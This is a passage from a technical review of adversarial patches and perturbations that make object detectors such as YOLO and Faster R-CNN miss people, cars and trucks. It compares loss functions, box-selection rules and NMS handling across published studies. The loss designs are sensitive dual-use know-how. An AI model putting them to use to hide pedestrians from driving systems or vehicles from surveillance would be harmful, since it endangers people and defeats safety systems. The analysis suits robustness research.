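| Quarter circle, patches trained against "car", "bus" and "truck" | 44.3% | 35.2% | 72% |

The objectness loss comes last in the first six rows, the reverse of the result for people. One reason is that the study counts a frame as a success even if YOLOv2 calls the car a bus, which favours the losses that change labels. The last row uses a stricter rule: a frame succeeds only if the detector reports no car, bus or truck. The class loss then drops below objectness, but the product loss still leads. Even under this rule, a car detected as some other object counts as a success, and most of the labels the detector gave in this test were "cake", "boat", "person" and "traffic light".

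The relabelling may be more extensive than the success rates suggest. Hoory and colleagues describe a version of YOLOv2 that applies its threshold to objectness alone, while the version Eykholt and colleagues attacked applies it to the product of objectness and class score. If the description is accurate, a patch that leaves objectness high in that objectness-only version can only relabel the car, however much it lowers the class score.

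The success rates also vary a great deal. On the side of the car, the product loss succeeded in 90% of frames with one set of patches but in only 12% with two sets, even though training each set for a narrower range of angles should have made the task easier. This difference makes the ranking of the losses uncertain, and Hoory and colleagues say there is no single answer to which is best. Their study is good evidence that the losses change different parts of the output, but weaker evidence about which one hides an object most reliably.

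In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) added faint noise to whole images and compared attacks on the separate parts of YOLOv4's training loss. At their strongest setting on the KITTI driving dataset, attacking the objectness loss cut mAP by 55.8 points from 80.1, compared with 10.7 points for the box position loss and 9.6 for the class loss.

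Choi and Tian's attack maximizes the objectness part of the training loss, which rises both when the network misses an object and when it detects one in empty background. Their example images show many false detections. The results therefore show that objectness is a sensitive output, but not that the objects vanished. To make objects vanish, the loss has to push objectness down specifically.

### Adding box overlap

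Losses published in 2025 and 2026 often include the position of the box as well as its scores. Cao and colleagues multiply the product by the IoU between the predicted box and the person:

L = max (oᵢ × cᵢ × IoUᵢ)

They take the ten boxes with the highest products in each image and measure how much each one overlaps the largest person box that the detector found before they applied the patch. The largest person is usually the closest to the car, so missing that person is the most dangerous failure.

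The weighting changes which box the loss acts on. Suppose one box has a product of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.9, and another has a product of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.3. A loss based on scores alone acts on the second box. Multiplying by IoU gives 0.54 and 0.24, so the loss acts on the first box, which fits the person much better.

In a pilot experiment, Cao and colleagues could not hide a person even in a single image by minimizing overlap (IoU) alone. IoU fell to around 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough for a detection. They then compared four losses on YOLOv3: IoU alone, IoU with the class score, IoU with objectness, and all three together. Combining all three worked best on every measure. Since all four losses include IoU, the experiment supports using both scores but doesn't show how much IoU adds.

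A comparison with T-SEA, an earlier attack that lowers the highest objectness score, comes closer to answering this. The figures below are averages over eight datasets not used in training, with each patch tested on the detector it was trained against. An image counts as having a hidden person if at least one person in it has no box touching them.

| Detector | AP left by objectness loss | AP left by overlap loss | Images with a hidden person, objectness loss | Images with a hidden person, overlap loss |
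|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20.71 | 12.83 | 67.18% | 71.28% |
| YOLOv3 | 35.07 | 22.30 | 58.36% | 60.38% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.83 | 3.21 | 80.09% | 75.34% |
| YOLOv4 | 65.37 | 62.58 | 23.78% | 25.68% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 43.16 | 32.39 | 51.29% | 68.98% |
| YOLOv5 | 64.10 | 54.40 | 40.77% | 45.29% |

The new attack lowered AP on all six detectors and hid more people on five. On YOLOv3, AP fell by almost 13 points, but the share of images with a hidden person rose by only two points. On YOLOv3-tiny, AP fell but people disappeared completely less often.

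A loss that contains IoU can produce this pattern because training can lower the loss by moving or shrinking the box without reducing its confidence. AP then drops although the detector still reports part of the person. The new attack also pads half of its training images to make people appear smaller, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

An attack called TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, adds separate terms instead of multiplying everything together. Its first term is the average confidence of all the "person" boxes above a threshold, so it acts on many boxes at once. The second is the average of IoU times confidence, which penalizes confident boxes that fit a real person. The third targets NMS. For each pair of high-scoring boxes, it is

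ln(1 + exp(IoU − τ)) × (confidence of the first box) × (confidence of the second box)

where τ is the overlap above which NMS treats two boxes as duplicates, typically 0.5. The paper's explanation is that this term makes boxes more likely to suppress each other. The formula suggests otherwise. Minimizing it pushes the boxes apart, and boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive NMS.

The third term may still help by lowering confidence. For two boxes with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 and an IoU of 0.8, the term equals 0.48. Separating the boxes completely reduces it to 0.27, while halving both confidences reduces it to 0.12. In tests on YOLOv5, removing any of the three terms weakened the attack, but this doesn't show whether the third term works by disrupting NMS or just by lowering the scores further.

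TriPatch left YOLOv2 with an mAP of 0.89 on INRIA, compared with 5.66 for Thys and colleagues' method. On YOLOv4 the figures were much closer, at 18.87 and 19.67. But reported results for Thys and colleagues' method against YOLOv2 vary widely, from 2.13 in Guesmi and colleagues' paper to 24.97 in Bagley and colleagues'. Differences in training and testing can evidently matter more than the difference between two losses, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that change only the loss.

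### Whether objectness is still the best target

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) compared patches that lower objectness, the class score or both in detectors such as YOLOv5 that recognize goods in shops without staff. Lowering both hid objects best in all cases. *IPG* (2025) also lowers both scores in YOLOv5, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines the average object confidence with a loss on the class.

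Thys and colleagues preferred minimising objectness to minimising the class score alone, and that choice still looks sound for hiding people from YOLO versions that have both scores. Their finding that objectness alone also beats a combination is less well supported. The way the scores are combined may partly explain why studies disagree. As the class score falls, minimising a product lowers objectness less strongly, while minimising a sum does not weaken in this way. A sum should therefore be less likely to produce a patch that only changes the person's label. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

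The preference for lowering objectness does not extend to every detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) minimizes the highest raw class score for recent YOLO versions without an objectness score. The class score also matters more in detectors with a region proposal stage, such as Faster R-CNN. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found that patches changed the classification loss most in these detectors, and usually changed objectness much less.

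## Hiding objects from Faster R-CNN

A patch can hide a person from Faster R-CNN at either of its two stages. It can stop the region proposal network (RPN) from passing on any box that frames the person, or it can make the second stage classify every such box as something else. The two attacks need different losses, and published results conflict on how well each works.

### Lowering the RPN's scores

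The region proposal network of Ren and colleagues sends the top-ranked proposals to the second stage, however low their scores. A loss that lowers every score in the image by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, so the second stage receives the same boxes.

In this invented example, the RPN passes on the best three of five boxes.

| Box | No patch | Every score halved | Person's boxes lowered | Person's boxes lowered further |
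|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, box 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Person, box 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Wall | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tree | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Road | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Boxes on the person passed on | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Two boxes with objectness scores of 0.20 and 0.15 would fall below YOLOv2's default threshold of 0.25, hiding the person. Faster R-CNN still ranks these boxes second and third, and drops them only when they score below the background.

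The first stage passes at most 300 proposals to the second. To exclude a person at this stage, a patch must push every usable box on them below 300 others, most of which show only background in an ordinary photograph. If non-maximum suppression (NMS) leaves fewer than 300 proposals, all of them go to the second stage, and lowering a box's score does not exclude it.

The hinge loss that Wu and colleagues used against Faster R-CNN stops lowering a box's raw score once it reaches −1, an objectness of about 0.27. If the 300th-ranked box in an image has an objectness of 0.05, a box on the person at 0.27 still reaches the second stage. Their patches still lowered average precision (AP) a good deal, probably because both stages use the same feature map, so a pattern that disturbs the RPN also disturbs the features that the second stage classifies.

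Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the RPN without relying on scores alone. Their loss acts on "positive" proposals, those with a confidence above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a real object. One term lowers the confidence of these proposals:

L_label = Σ log(sⱼ), summed over the positive proposals

The other term pushes the RPN's corrections to each box towards a value that is far too large. The RPN measures horizontal shifts in anchor widths, so a false correction of 2 moves a box two anchor widths to the side. Such a box can be useless even if it keeps its rank, because the second stage classifies a region that no longer contains the object.

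The attack changes every pixel slightly, so it is not a patch. On a Faster R-CNN with the VGG-16 backbone, it cut mAP from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise lowered it by half a point. The optimization would have stopped early if no positive proposals remained, but it always ran to its limit of 210 steps. Some positive proposals therefore probably survived, and the damage to box shapes and shared features may have caused much of the drop in mAP.

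Li, Tian and colleagues hoped that attacking the RPN, a component shared by many detectors, would make the attack universal, but its effect depended heavily on the backbone. The perturbation computed for VGG-16 reduced the score of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone from 59.5 to 47.9, while one computed for ResNet-50 reduced it to 10.5. The study shows that an attacker can disable an RPN, but a patch controls far fewer pixels than these perturbations do.

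In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) tried Thys and colleagues' loss, which lowers the highest objectness score, and report that it had "nearly no influence" on Faster R-CNN. They give no figures for this and switched to class scores. The other two studies, which this finding seems to contradict, used different losses. Lowering the highest score affects one box at a time, which does little when hundreds of boxes go through, while the losses of Wu and colleagues and Li, Tian and colleagues add up the contributions of many boxes.

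### Changing the classification of every proposal

When a patch lowers a proposal's person probability, the detector drops the box only if most of the lost probability moves to "background". If most of it moves to "dog", the detector reports a dog. As with YOLO's class loss, a loss that only lowers the person probability does not distinguish between these outcomes.

Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful if no box of the correct class overlaps the object, so the detector can either miss the object or mislabel it. In one of their examples, several attacks made Faster R-CNN detect nothing, while two others made it label the person as a bird, one of them with 96% confidence.

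An attack on the second stage also has to deal with NMS between the stages, which either keeps or removes each proposal and so has no useful derivative. With a limit of 0.7, NMS keeps two proposals if their IoU is 0.69 but removes the lower-scoring one if it is 0.71.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, found a simple way around this. Their aim was mostly to make Faster R-CNN mislabel stop signs, but the technique does not depend on that aim. Each training step goes as follows:

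1. Paste a randomly transformed copy of the sign into an image and run the RPN.
2. Let NMS and the other pruning steps reduce the proposals to a final set of m boxes.
3. Treat the coordinates of these boxes as constants.
4. Classify the contents of each box and average the m classification losses.
5. Follow the gradient of this average back to the pixels of the sign, change them, and start again with a new run of the RPN.

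The quantity to minimize is

(1/m) Σ L(F(rᵢ), y′), summed over the m surviving proposals

where rᵢ is the region inside box i, F is the second-stage classifier, and L measures how far its answer is from the label y′ that the attacker wants. The full loss also averages over random backgrounds and transformations, and a further term keeps the sign close to its normal appearance. For a vanishing attack, y′ would be "background".

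The gradient measures how changing a pixel affects the classification of the current boxes, but not how it moves those boxes or changes which ones survive. Suppose boxes A and B survive in one step and the update lowers the person probability in both. If the next run of the RPN replaces B with box C, the following update uses the average over A and C. The method therefore corrects for new boxes one step late, which Chen and colleagues found good enough in practice.

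Ren and colleagues had already treated the proposals as fixed in one of their methods for training the detector, which ignores the derivatives of the proposals' coordinates. It gave results close to those of their main method and cut training time by 25–50%.

An average gives every surviving proposal equal weight, even those that fit the object badly. Zhu and colleagues compared averaging with a loss on only the highest-scoring box and a loss that weights each box by its IoU with the object. For each image, they optimized small patches, including their shape and position, and measured how much of the object the patches had to cover to reach a success rate of at least 95%. They tested YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object.

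| Boxes in the loss | People, Mask R-CNN | People, YOLOv3 | Cars, Mask R-CNN | Cars, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring box only | 19.99% | 12.99% | 17.44% | 3.30% |
| All detected boxes, equally | 14.49% | 6.59% | 4.94% | 2.97% |
| All detected boxes, weighted by IoU | 9.70% | 5.61% | 4.68% | 2.81% |

Attacking one box at a time is the worst choice in every column. For cars, it makes Mask R-CNN look more than five times as hard to attack as YOLOv3. When the loss includes all the boxes, the ratio falls to about 1.7. For people, the ratio does not shrink this way, so a poor loss explains only some of the apparent robustness of two-stage detectors.

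### Objectness or class score

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* applied the objectness, class and product losses to YOLOv5 and to a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each detector was trained on photographs of 21 kinds of snack and, separately, on photographs of 10 kinds of fruit. The patches sat at random positions inside each object's box.

The product of the objectness and class scores was the best loss throughout. Of the two scores alone, objectness worked better against YOLOv5 and class score against Faster R-CNN. The paper's explanation is that Faster R-CNN examines each region again after the RPN, so lowering the objectness score may not be enough to hide an object. This fits how the detector ranks its proposals. The objectness loss also targets only the highest score, which is the weakest way to attack a ranked list.

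The meaning of "objectness" is less clear for Faster R-CNN. The paper describes the detector as computing both scores after region pooling, but the standard design computes objectness earlier, in the RPN. If the loss acted on a score other than the RPN's objectness, the result is weaker evidence about attacks on the RPN.

The paper plots the three losses but gives exact figures only for the product. The table below shows the share of objects that each detector missed behind a random-noise patch and behind the better of two trained patches. The last column covers the objects that were still detected behind noise and estimates how many of them the trained patch hid, assuming that it also hides everything the noise hides.

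| Test | Noise patch | Trained patch | Removed beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, YOLOv5 | 33.6% | 91.1% | 87% |
| Snacks, Faster R-CNN | 65.7% | 81.5% | 46% |
| Fruit, YOLOv5 | 39.4% | 95.1% | 92% |
| Fruit, Faster R-CNN | 70.4% | 92.2% | 74% |

The trained pattern affects Faster R-CNN less than YOLO, but covering the object affects it much more. Both detectors miss more than 90% of the fruit behind the trained patch, and only the results with the noise patch show that they fail for different reasons.

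In many of its misses, Faster R-CNN may have detected the object but mislabeled it. The study also measured how much of each original box the attack removed. For snacks, this was 90.6% on YOLOv5, close to its miss rate, but only 43.5% on Faster R-CNN, about half its miss rate. The paper credits the RPN with preserving the boxes. An object that keeps its box but counts as missed has probably received another label, as one would expect from a loss that includes the class score.

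### A YOLOv2 patch that works better than Faster R-CNN's own

Wu and colleagues trained patches on several detectors and tested each patch on all of them, pasting it digitally onto people in photographs. Their two Faster R-CNN models both use a ResNet-50 backbone. R50-C4 proposes regions from a feature map at a single resolution, and R50-FPN uses a feature pyramid, a set of maps at several resolutions. Wu and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model from scratch.

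The table gives AP for people. Each percentage is the remaining AP as a share of the AP with a plain grey patch. "Own patch" means the patch trained on the detector being tested.

| Detector | No patch | Grey patch | Own patch | YOLOv2's patch | Strongest patch tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 78.7 | 45.9 | 24.5 (53%) | 21.1 (46%) | 19.7 (43%) |
| R50-C4, retrained | 78.7 | 49.6 | 23.9 (48%) | 19.0 (38%) | 19.0 (38%) |
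| R50-FPN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 (47%) | 21.5 (43%) | 21.5 (43%) |
| R50-FPN, retrained | 82.1 | 50.8 | 18.8 (37%) | 21.4 (42%) | 16.8 (33%) |
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 (22%) | 10.7 (22%) | 10.7 (22%) |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 (27%) | 18.1 (28%) | 17.8 (27%) |

When attacked with patches trained against them, the original Faster R-CNN models keep about half of the AP they have under a grey patch, and the YOLO models keep about a quarter. This comparison may overstate how much more robust the two-stage design is, because the YOLOv2 patch lowers AP more than the models' own patches do on three of the four Faster R-CNN versions.

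That should not have happened if training had found the strongest patch. All the patches had the same number of pixels, so training against R50-C4 could in principle have produced the YOLOv2 pattern. It did not, so 53% overstates the robustness of R50-C4. The strongest patch in the table lowers the figure to 43%, and an untried patch might lower it further.

One possible explanation is that the R50-FPN patch got stuck in a poor local minimum. In an experiment designed for another purpose, Wu and colleagues took the finished YOLOv2 patch and trained it further against R50-FPN. If the R50-FPN patch had merely got stuck, this better starting point should have helped. Instead, AP on R50-FPN rose from 21.5 to 24.2, so the extra training weakened the patch against the detector it was meant to fool.

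This suggests that the training was lowering the wrong quantity. On Faster R-CNN, the loss lowered only the RPN's objectness, while AP depends on the probabilities from the second stage. The shorter side of each Faster R-CNN image was also 250 pixels in training but 800 in testing, whereas the YOLO models used 640 × 640 pixels for both. This mismatch can't be the whole problem, because shrinking the training images had made the patches stronger. The 2.7-point difference also comes from only one patch.

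The YOLOv2 patch may have had an advantage because its loss lowered the score for "person", whereas the RPN's objectness score covers objects of every kind. A pattern that suppresses evidence of people could also mislead Faster R-CNN's second stage. But Wu and colleagues trained the YOLOv3 patch with the same loss, and it did worse than all four Faster R-CNN models' own patches. The comparison doesn't include a patch trained on Faster R-CNN's class probabilities, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

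Patches trained on Faster R-CNN transferred weakly to YOLO. With the patch trained on R50-C4, YOLOv2 still had an AP of 37.9, not far below the 48 it had with a grey patch. In the study of unmanned stores, patches trained on its Faster R-CNN made YOLOv5 miss at most 50.3% of snacks, compared with 33.6% for noise. These patches may be less effective against all detectors because training on Faster R-CNN works less well.

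Optimization difficulty therefore explains part of the gap in the table, but perhaps not all of it. Even against the strongest patch tested, the Faster R-CNN models keep 33% to 43% of the AP they have under a grey patch, compared with 22% and 27% for the YOLO models. The two copies of R50-FPN differ only in their weights, yet they are 10 points apart in both comparisons, so the remaining gap of 6 to 21 points is not much larger than the variation within one architecture.

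### Region pooling and receptive fields

In *DPAttack*, Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) argue that Faster R-CNN's architecture makes it harder to fool. Its feature map is only 4 times smaller than the image, compared with 32 times for YOLOv4, so each feature should respond to a smaller part of the image. Region pooling collects all the features inside a proposal, which they say contribute equally to its classification. A small patch would spoil a few features, and the detector could still identify the object from the rest.

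The argument about receptive fields is weak because the spacing of the features does not determine how much of the image each one responds to. In one of Ren and colleagues' networks, neighbouring RPN positions are only 16 pixels apart, but each responds to a region 228 pixels across. A factor of 4 also applies only to the finest level of a feature pyramid, which mainly serves small objects.

Pooling is a more plausible reason. If the detector pools a region into 7 × 7 cells and a patch covers a tenth of the region, the patch directly covers only about five of the 49 cells. But in Girshick's original design, pooling keeps the strongest response in each cell, and later layers combine the cells with learned weights, so a patch that creates a few very strong responses could still dominate the result.

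*DPAttack* draws thin grids and star-like shapes over each object and optimizes them for one image at a time. Its success rate is the share of images in which the attack removes every box.

| Shape | YOLOv4: success | YOLOv4: pixels changed | Faster R-CNN: success | Faster R-CNN: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 × 1 lines | 75% | 0.45% | 15.3% | 0.55% |
| Star, smaller | 96.2% | 0.89% | 65.4% | 1.05% |
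| Grid, 2 × 2 lines | 100% | 0.87% | 61.5% | 1.10% |
| Star, full size | 100% | 1.14% | 78.8% | 1.27% |
| Grid, 3 × 3 lines | 100% | 1.29% | 86.5% | 1.47% |
| Grid, 4 × 4 lines | 100% | 1.54% | 84.6% | 1.63% |

Faster R-CNN is clearly harder to fool in this test. A single cross almost always fails, while grids that reach more of the object usually succeed, as the pooling argument predicts. However, the denser grids also change more pixels, and the success rate closely follows the number of changed pixels, whatever the shape. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the grids succeed because they reach more of the object or because they change more pixels.

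Zhu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they use the same loss with two or four rectangles. For people, going from two rectangles to four cut the total area needed on Faster R-CNN by 30%, from 18.41% to 12.82% of the object. The area fell by 20% on Mask R-CNN and 7% on YOLOv3, but rose by 6% on SSD, another one-stage detector. Spreading the attack out helped most against the detectors that pool regions, which is evidence for this part of the explanation.

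Pooling may dilute an optimized pattern, but it evidently does not make Faster R-CNN tolerant of missing information. If pooling protected the detector from local damage in general, a plain grey patch should harm it less than it harms YOLO. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, grey patches instead lowered the AP of the Faster R-CNN models by around 30 points and that of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 by about 16. In the study of unmanned stores, random noise likewise hid about twice as many snacks from Faster R-CNN as from YOLOv5.

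### Comparing one-stage and two-stage detectors

Zhu and colleagues' best method had to cover 9.36% of a person to hide them from Faster R-CNN, compared with 6.39% for SSD and 5.61% for YOLOv3. They took all the detectors from one software toolbox and used the same confidence threshold of 0.3, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, the threshold applies to a class probability in Faster R-CNN and to a score that combines objectness and class in YOLOv3. If one detector normally gives people 0.99 and another gives them 0.7, the attack has to lower the first detector's score by more.

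AP avoids the choice of a threshold, but image size still matters because a larger input gives the detector more detail of both the patch and the person around it. The backbones also differ: Zhu and colleagues' Faster R-CNN uses ResNet-50, SSD uses VGG-16 and YOLOv3 uses Darknet-53. Since the choice of backbone strongly changed the effect of attacks on the RPN, a difference between these detectors may not be due to the number of stages.

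The larger benchmark by Zheng and colleagues fixed the image size at 416 × 416 pixels and trained patches on each detector under attack. Without any defence, AP for people averaged 46.37 across the hiding attacks on Faster R-CNN and 46.03 on YOLOv5. Mask R-CNN averaged 28.89, almost the same as YOLOv3 at 28.4. YOLOv2 averaged 21.73, while YOLOv7 averaged 65.14, well above both two-stage detectors.

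Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN share the same basic design, yet they differ by 17 points in this benchmark. They were nearly equal in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference may come from the mix of attacks, since the benchmark has 94 patches for 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, fewer than one for each pairing. The figures also aren't corrected for the patch covering the object, which affects some detectors more than others.

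*DisPatch* also found both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN vulnerable to all three patch attacks it tried. The older studies give reasonable evidence that small, optimized patches need more area to fool Faster R-CNN than YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. The 2025 benchmark does not support extending that finding to two-stage detectors in general, and the result for YOLOv7 contradicts such an extension.

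## Detectors without anchors or an objectness score

The loss that worked best for hiding people from YOLOv2 lowers the objectness score. YOLOv8 and several later versions have no such score, so a patch has to lower something else.

### What changed in the detector

YOLOv2 adjusts five preset anchors in every grid cell. YOLOv8 has no preset shapes: it treats each grid position as a point and predicts how far the four sides of the box lie from it. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*, a guide from the company that develops YOLOv8, the detector uses three grids, with points 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. An image of 640 × 640 pixels therefore has 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 points, and each point produces one candidate box:

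[x, y, width, height, class 1, class 2, … class n]

These detectors have no objectness score, so a box's confidence is its highest class score. Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025) write in *TACO*, a study of adversarial camouflage for trucks, that the objectness score had proved redundant.

In YOLOv2, the class scores sum to one, so lowering the "person" score raises the scores of other classes. The code that Ultralytics publishes instead separately converts each raw class score to a value between 0 and 1, so all of them can be close to zero at once. A patch that lowers the person score no longer has to push the box towards another label, although it still can.

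A YOLO model's version name doesn't reliably show whether it has these changes. Ultralytics' main software package gives YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 the new kind of output and calls them YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u, while separate packages keep the original designs. In a paper that reports an attack, "YOLOv5" may refer to either design.

| Version | Preset anchors | Objectness score | NMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
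| YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u | No | No | Yes |
| YOLOv8 and YOLO11 | No | No | Yes |
| YOLOv10 | No | No | No |
| YOLO26 | No | No | By default |

YOLOv10 brought detection without non-maximum suppression (NMS) to the YOLO family, according to Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLO11*. YOLO26, the company's latest release, is trained with two output branches, called heads, so it can run with or without NMS. The one-to-many head produces several candidates per object and needs NMS, while the one-to-one head learns to produce a single box per object. Ultralytics makes the one-to-many head the default because it scores 0.6 to 0.8 mAP points higher on COCO. Users have to turn NMS off to use the one-to-one head.

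Detectors that still use NMS still have the problem of spare boxes. Because of this, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), who attacked YOLOv8s with faint changes to the whole image in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, count a person as hidden only if no matching box remains after NMS.

### Replacing the objectness loss

A loss written for YOLOv2 can fail on YOLOv8 without producing an error. The fifth number for each box is objectness in YOLOv2 but the first class score in YOLOv8, which is "person" in a detector trained on COCO. Code that minimizes the fifth number would lower the person score by accident, and the attack might seem to work. Code for the product loss, which is meant to multiply objectness by the person score, would instead multiply the person score by the "bicycle" score, which comes next. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.01, the product is 0.009, so the loss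 is almost zero before training starts. A weak patch from such a run would not be evidence that YOLOv8 is robust.

The simplest replacement for the objectness score is the highest "person" score. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses raw person scores from both heads to attack YOLOv10b, although the detector normally runs with only the one-to-one head.

A low objectness score also capped the score of every class, which a low person score does not do. Suppose patch A leaves a box with scores of 0.10 for "person" and 0.60 for "dog", while patch B leaves 0.20 for "person" and 0.15 for "dog". Minimizing the person score would select patch A, but the detector would report a dog at a threshold of 0.25. Patch B has the lower maximum score over all classes, so minimizing that maximum would select it, and the detector would report nothing.

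If the loss uses the maximum score over all classes, an object other than the person can determine its value. For example, a parked car elsewhere in the photograph might score 0.95, and a patch on the person may hardly affect that score. The loss therefore needs a rule for which boxes to include.

### Why TACO's choice of boxes mattered

Dimitriu and colleagues optimized the paintwork of a simulated military truck against YOLOv8X, the largest YOLOv8 model. Their class loss is

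L_cls = −Σ ln(1 − b), summed over the selected boxes and all 80 classes

where b is the score of one class in one box. A score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, a score of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a score of 0.05 adds only 0.05. The slope with respect to the raw score equals b, so a confident detection has a strong influence on training, as with the hinge loss.

A second term lowers the overlap between the predicted boxes and the truck:

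L_IoU = Σ IoU, summed over the boxes whose IoU with the truck exceeds 0.45

The attack loss is L_cls + 0.01 × L_IoU, and a further term keeps the texture smooth.

Dimitriu and colleagues select boxes for the class loss using "intersection over prediction" (IoP), which divides the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone. They include a box if its IoP with the truck is above 0.6. Earlier camouflage studies selected boxes by IoU.

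The difference matters for small boxes. In this invented example, the truck fills a 400 × 200 pixel box, and the IoU rule has a cut-off of 0.45.

| Predicted box | Size in pixels | IoU | IoP | Included by IoU | Included by IoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole truck | 400 × 200 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the truck's side | 100 × 100 | 0.125 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Truck with its surroundings | 800 × 400 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No | No |

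When Dimitriu and colleagues selected boxes by IoU, YOLOv8 stopped reporting the truck but reported parts of it as apples or suitcases. The loss covered all 80 classes but left out the small boxes around these parts, so it did not penalize a pattern that looked like an apple within one of them. Selecting by IoP added these boxes to the loss, and the false objects disappeared from the example views.

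The example views are the only evidence for this, since the study doesn't count the false objects. Its average precision (AP) would not reveal them either, because it covers only cars and trucks, which the study merges into one class. The IoP rule also leaves out boxes that lie mostly beside the truck, such as those around objects that some textures made YOLOv8 report in the empty surroundings.

IoP selection also guards against a weakness in the overlap term, which stops acting on a box once its IoU falls below 0.45. Such a box already counts as a miss under AP. If it has shrunk to cover only part of the truck, its IoP is still high, so the class loss continues to lower its score.

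On images from new locations, the class loss alone cut YOLOv8's AP from 72.95 to 2.83, and adding the overlap term cut it further to 1.89. The overlap term made more difference on Faster R-CNN, which the texture wasn't trained against, lowering its AP from 48.84 to 37.86. The study reports one result per loss, so the one-point difference on YOLOv8 could be due to chance.

### Results on YOLOv8 and later versions

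The table gives AP on a scale from 0 to 100. In each row, the attack had access to the detector it was tested on, and the tests were digital.

| Detector and attack | What the pattern covers | Test images | IoU required | AP before | AP with trained pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8X, TACO | About 80% of the truck's visible surface | Rendered scenes | 0.5 | 72.95 (plain paint) | 0.99 |
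| YOLOv8, TriPatch | Patch on a person | INRIA | Several values | 100 (no patch) | 7.42 |
| YOLOv9, TriPatch | Patch on a person | INRIA | Several values | 100 (no patch) | 6.95 |
| YOLOv10b, Voronoi pattern | Patch on a person | COCO | 0.5 to 0.95 | 45 (untrained pattern) | 39 to 42 |
| YOLOv10b, Voronoi pattern | All of a person's clothing | Rendered people | 0.5 to 0.95 | 59 to 70 (untrained pattern) | 26 to 29 |

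The TACO result shows that a texture covering most of an object can make YOLOv8 miss it almost completely, but it doesn't show that a small patch can do the same. A texture of random pixels left the AP at 67.05, so merely changing the object's appearance explains little of the drop in AP.

TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, is closer to the usual printed patch. The study's baseline is 100 because the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs serve as the ground truth. The comparison lacks a control patch, so part of the drop comes from covering the person.

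The Voronoi patterns from *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* consist of flat areas of colour from a camouflage palette. Training can move the 256 points that define these areas but can't change the colours. Used as ordinary patches, the trained patterns lowered AP by only 2 to 6 points more than untrained ones did. When the pattern replaced all of a person's clothing, the difference was 32 to 43 points. Both tests used the same detector, so its design can't explain the weak result for the patches. The clothing covered more of each person, and its patterns were also trained on rendered people like the ones in the test.

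*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested freely optimized patches on YOLOv10b, using COCO photographs. Each patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box, so it covered 10% of a 100 × 250 pixel box. The detector's AP was 59 without patches and 52 with grey patches. The paper ran four experiments, including some on detectors retrained to resist patches. In the simplest experiment, the optimized patches lowered AP to as much as 16 points below the grey-patch score.

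That drop looks small partly because each person had only a 50% chance of receiving a patch. A pattern that hid every patched person and left the others alone would lower AP by about 22 points from the grey-patch score, to roughly 30, so a loss of 16 points is most of the drop this test could show.

### Are the newer detectors harder to fool?

The TriPatch study attacked old and new YOLO versions under the same conditions. The table gives the mAP remaining on INRIA when each patch was tested on the detector it was trained against.

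| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 13.89 | 19.67 | 13.39 | 16.24 | 15.78 |
| TriPatch | 11.98 | 18.87 | 6.19 | 7.42 | 6.95 |

The results for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 fall within the range of those for the older versions in both rows. The 2019 method, in the first row, must use some substitute for objectness on these two detectors, but it still removed about 84% of their detection score. TriPatch did better, but it also beat the 2019 method by a similar margin on YOLOv5, so its advantage is not specific to detectors without objectness.

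A second comparison uses patches trained on other detectors, which avoids the question of which loss is right for YOLOv8. Cao and colleagues trained patches on older detectors and also tested them on YOLOv8 and YOLO11. The figures below are averages over six of these patches, excluding the two trained on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 themselves. As before, a person counts as hidden if no box touches them.

| Detector under attack | Remaining mAP | Images with a hidden person |
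|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 62.8 | 35.9% |
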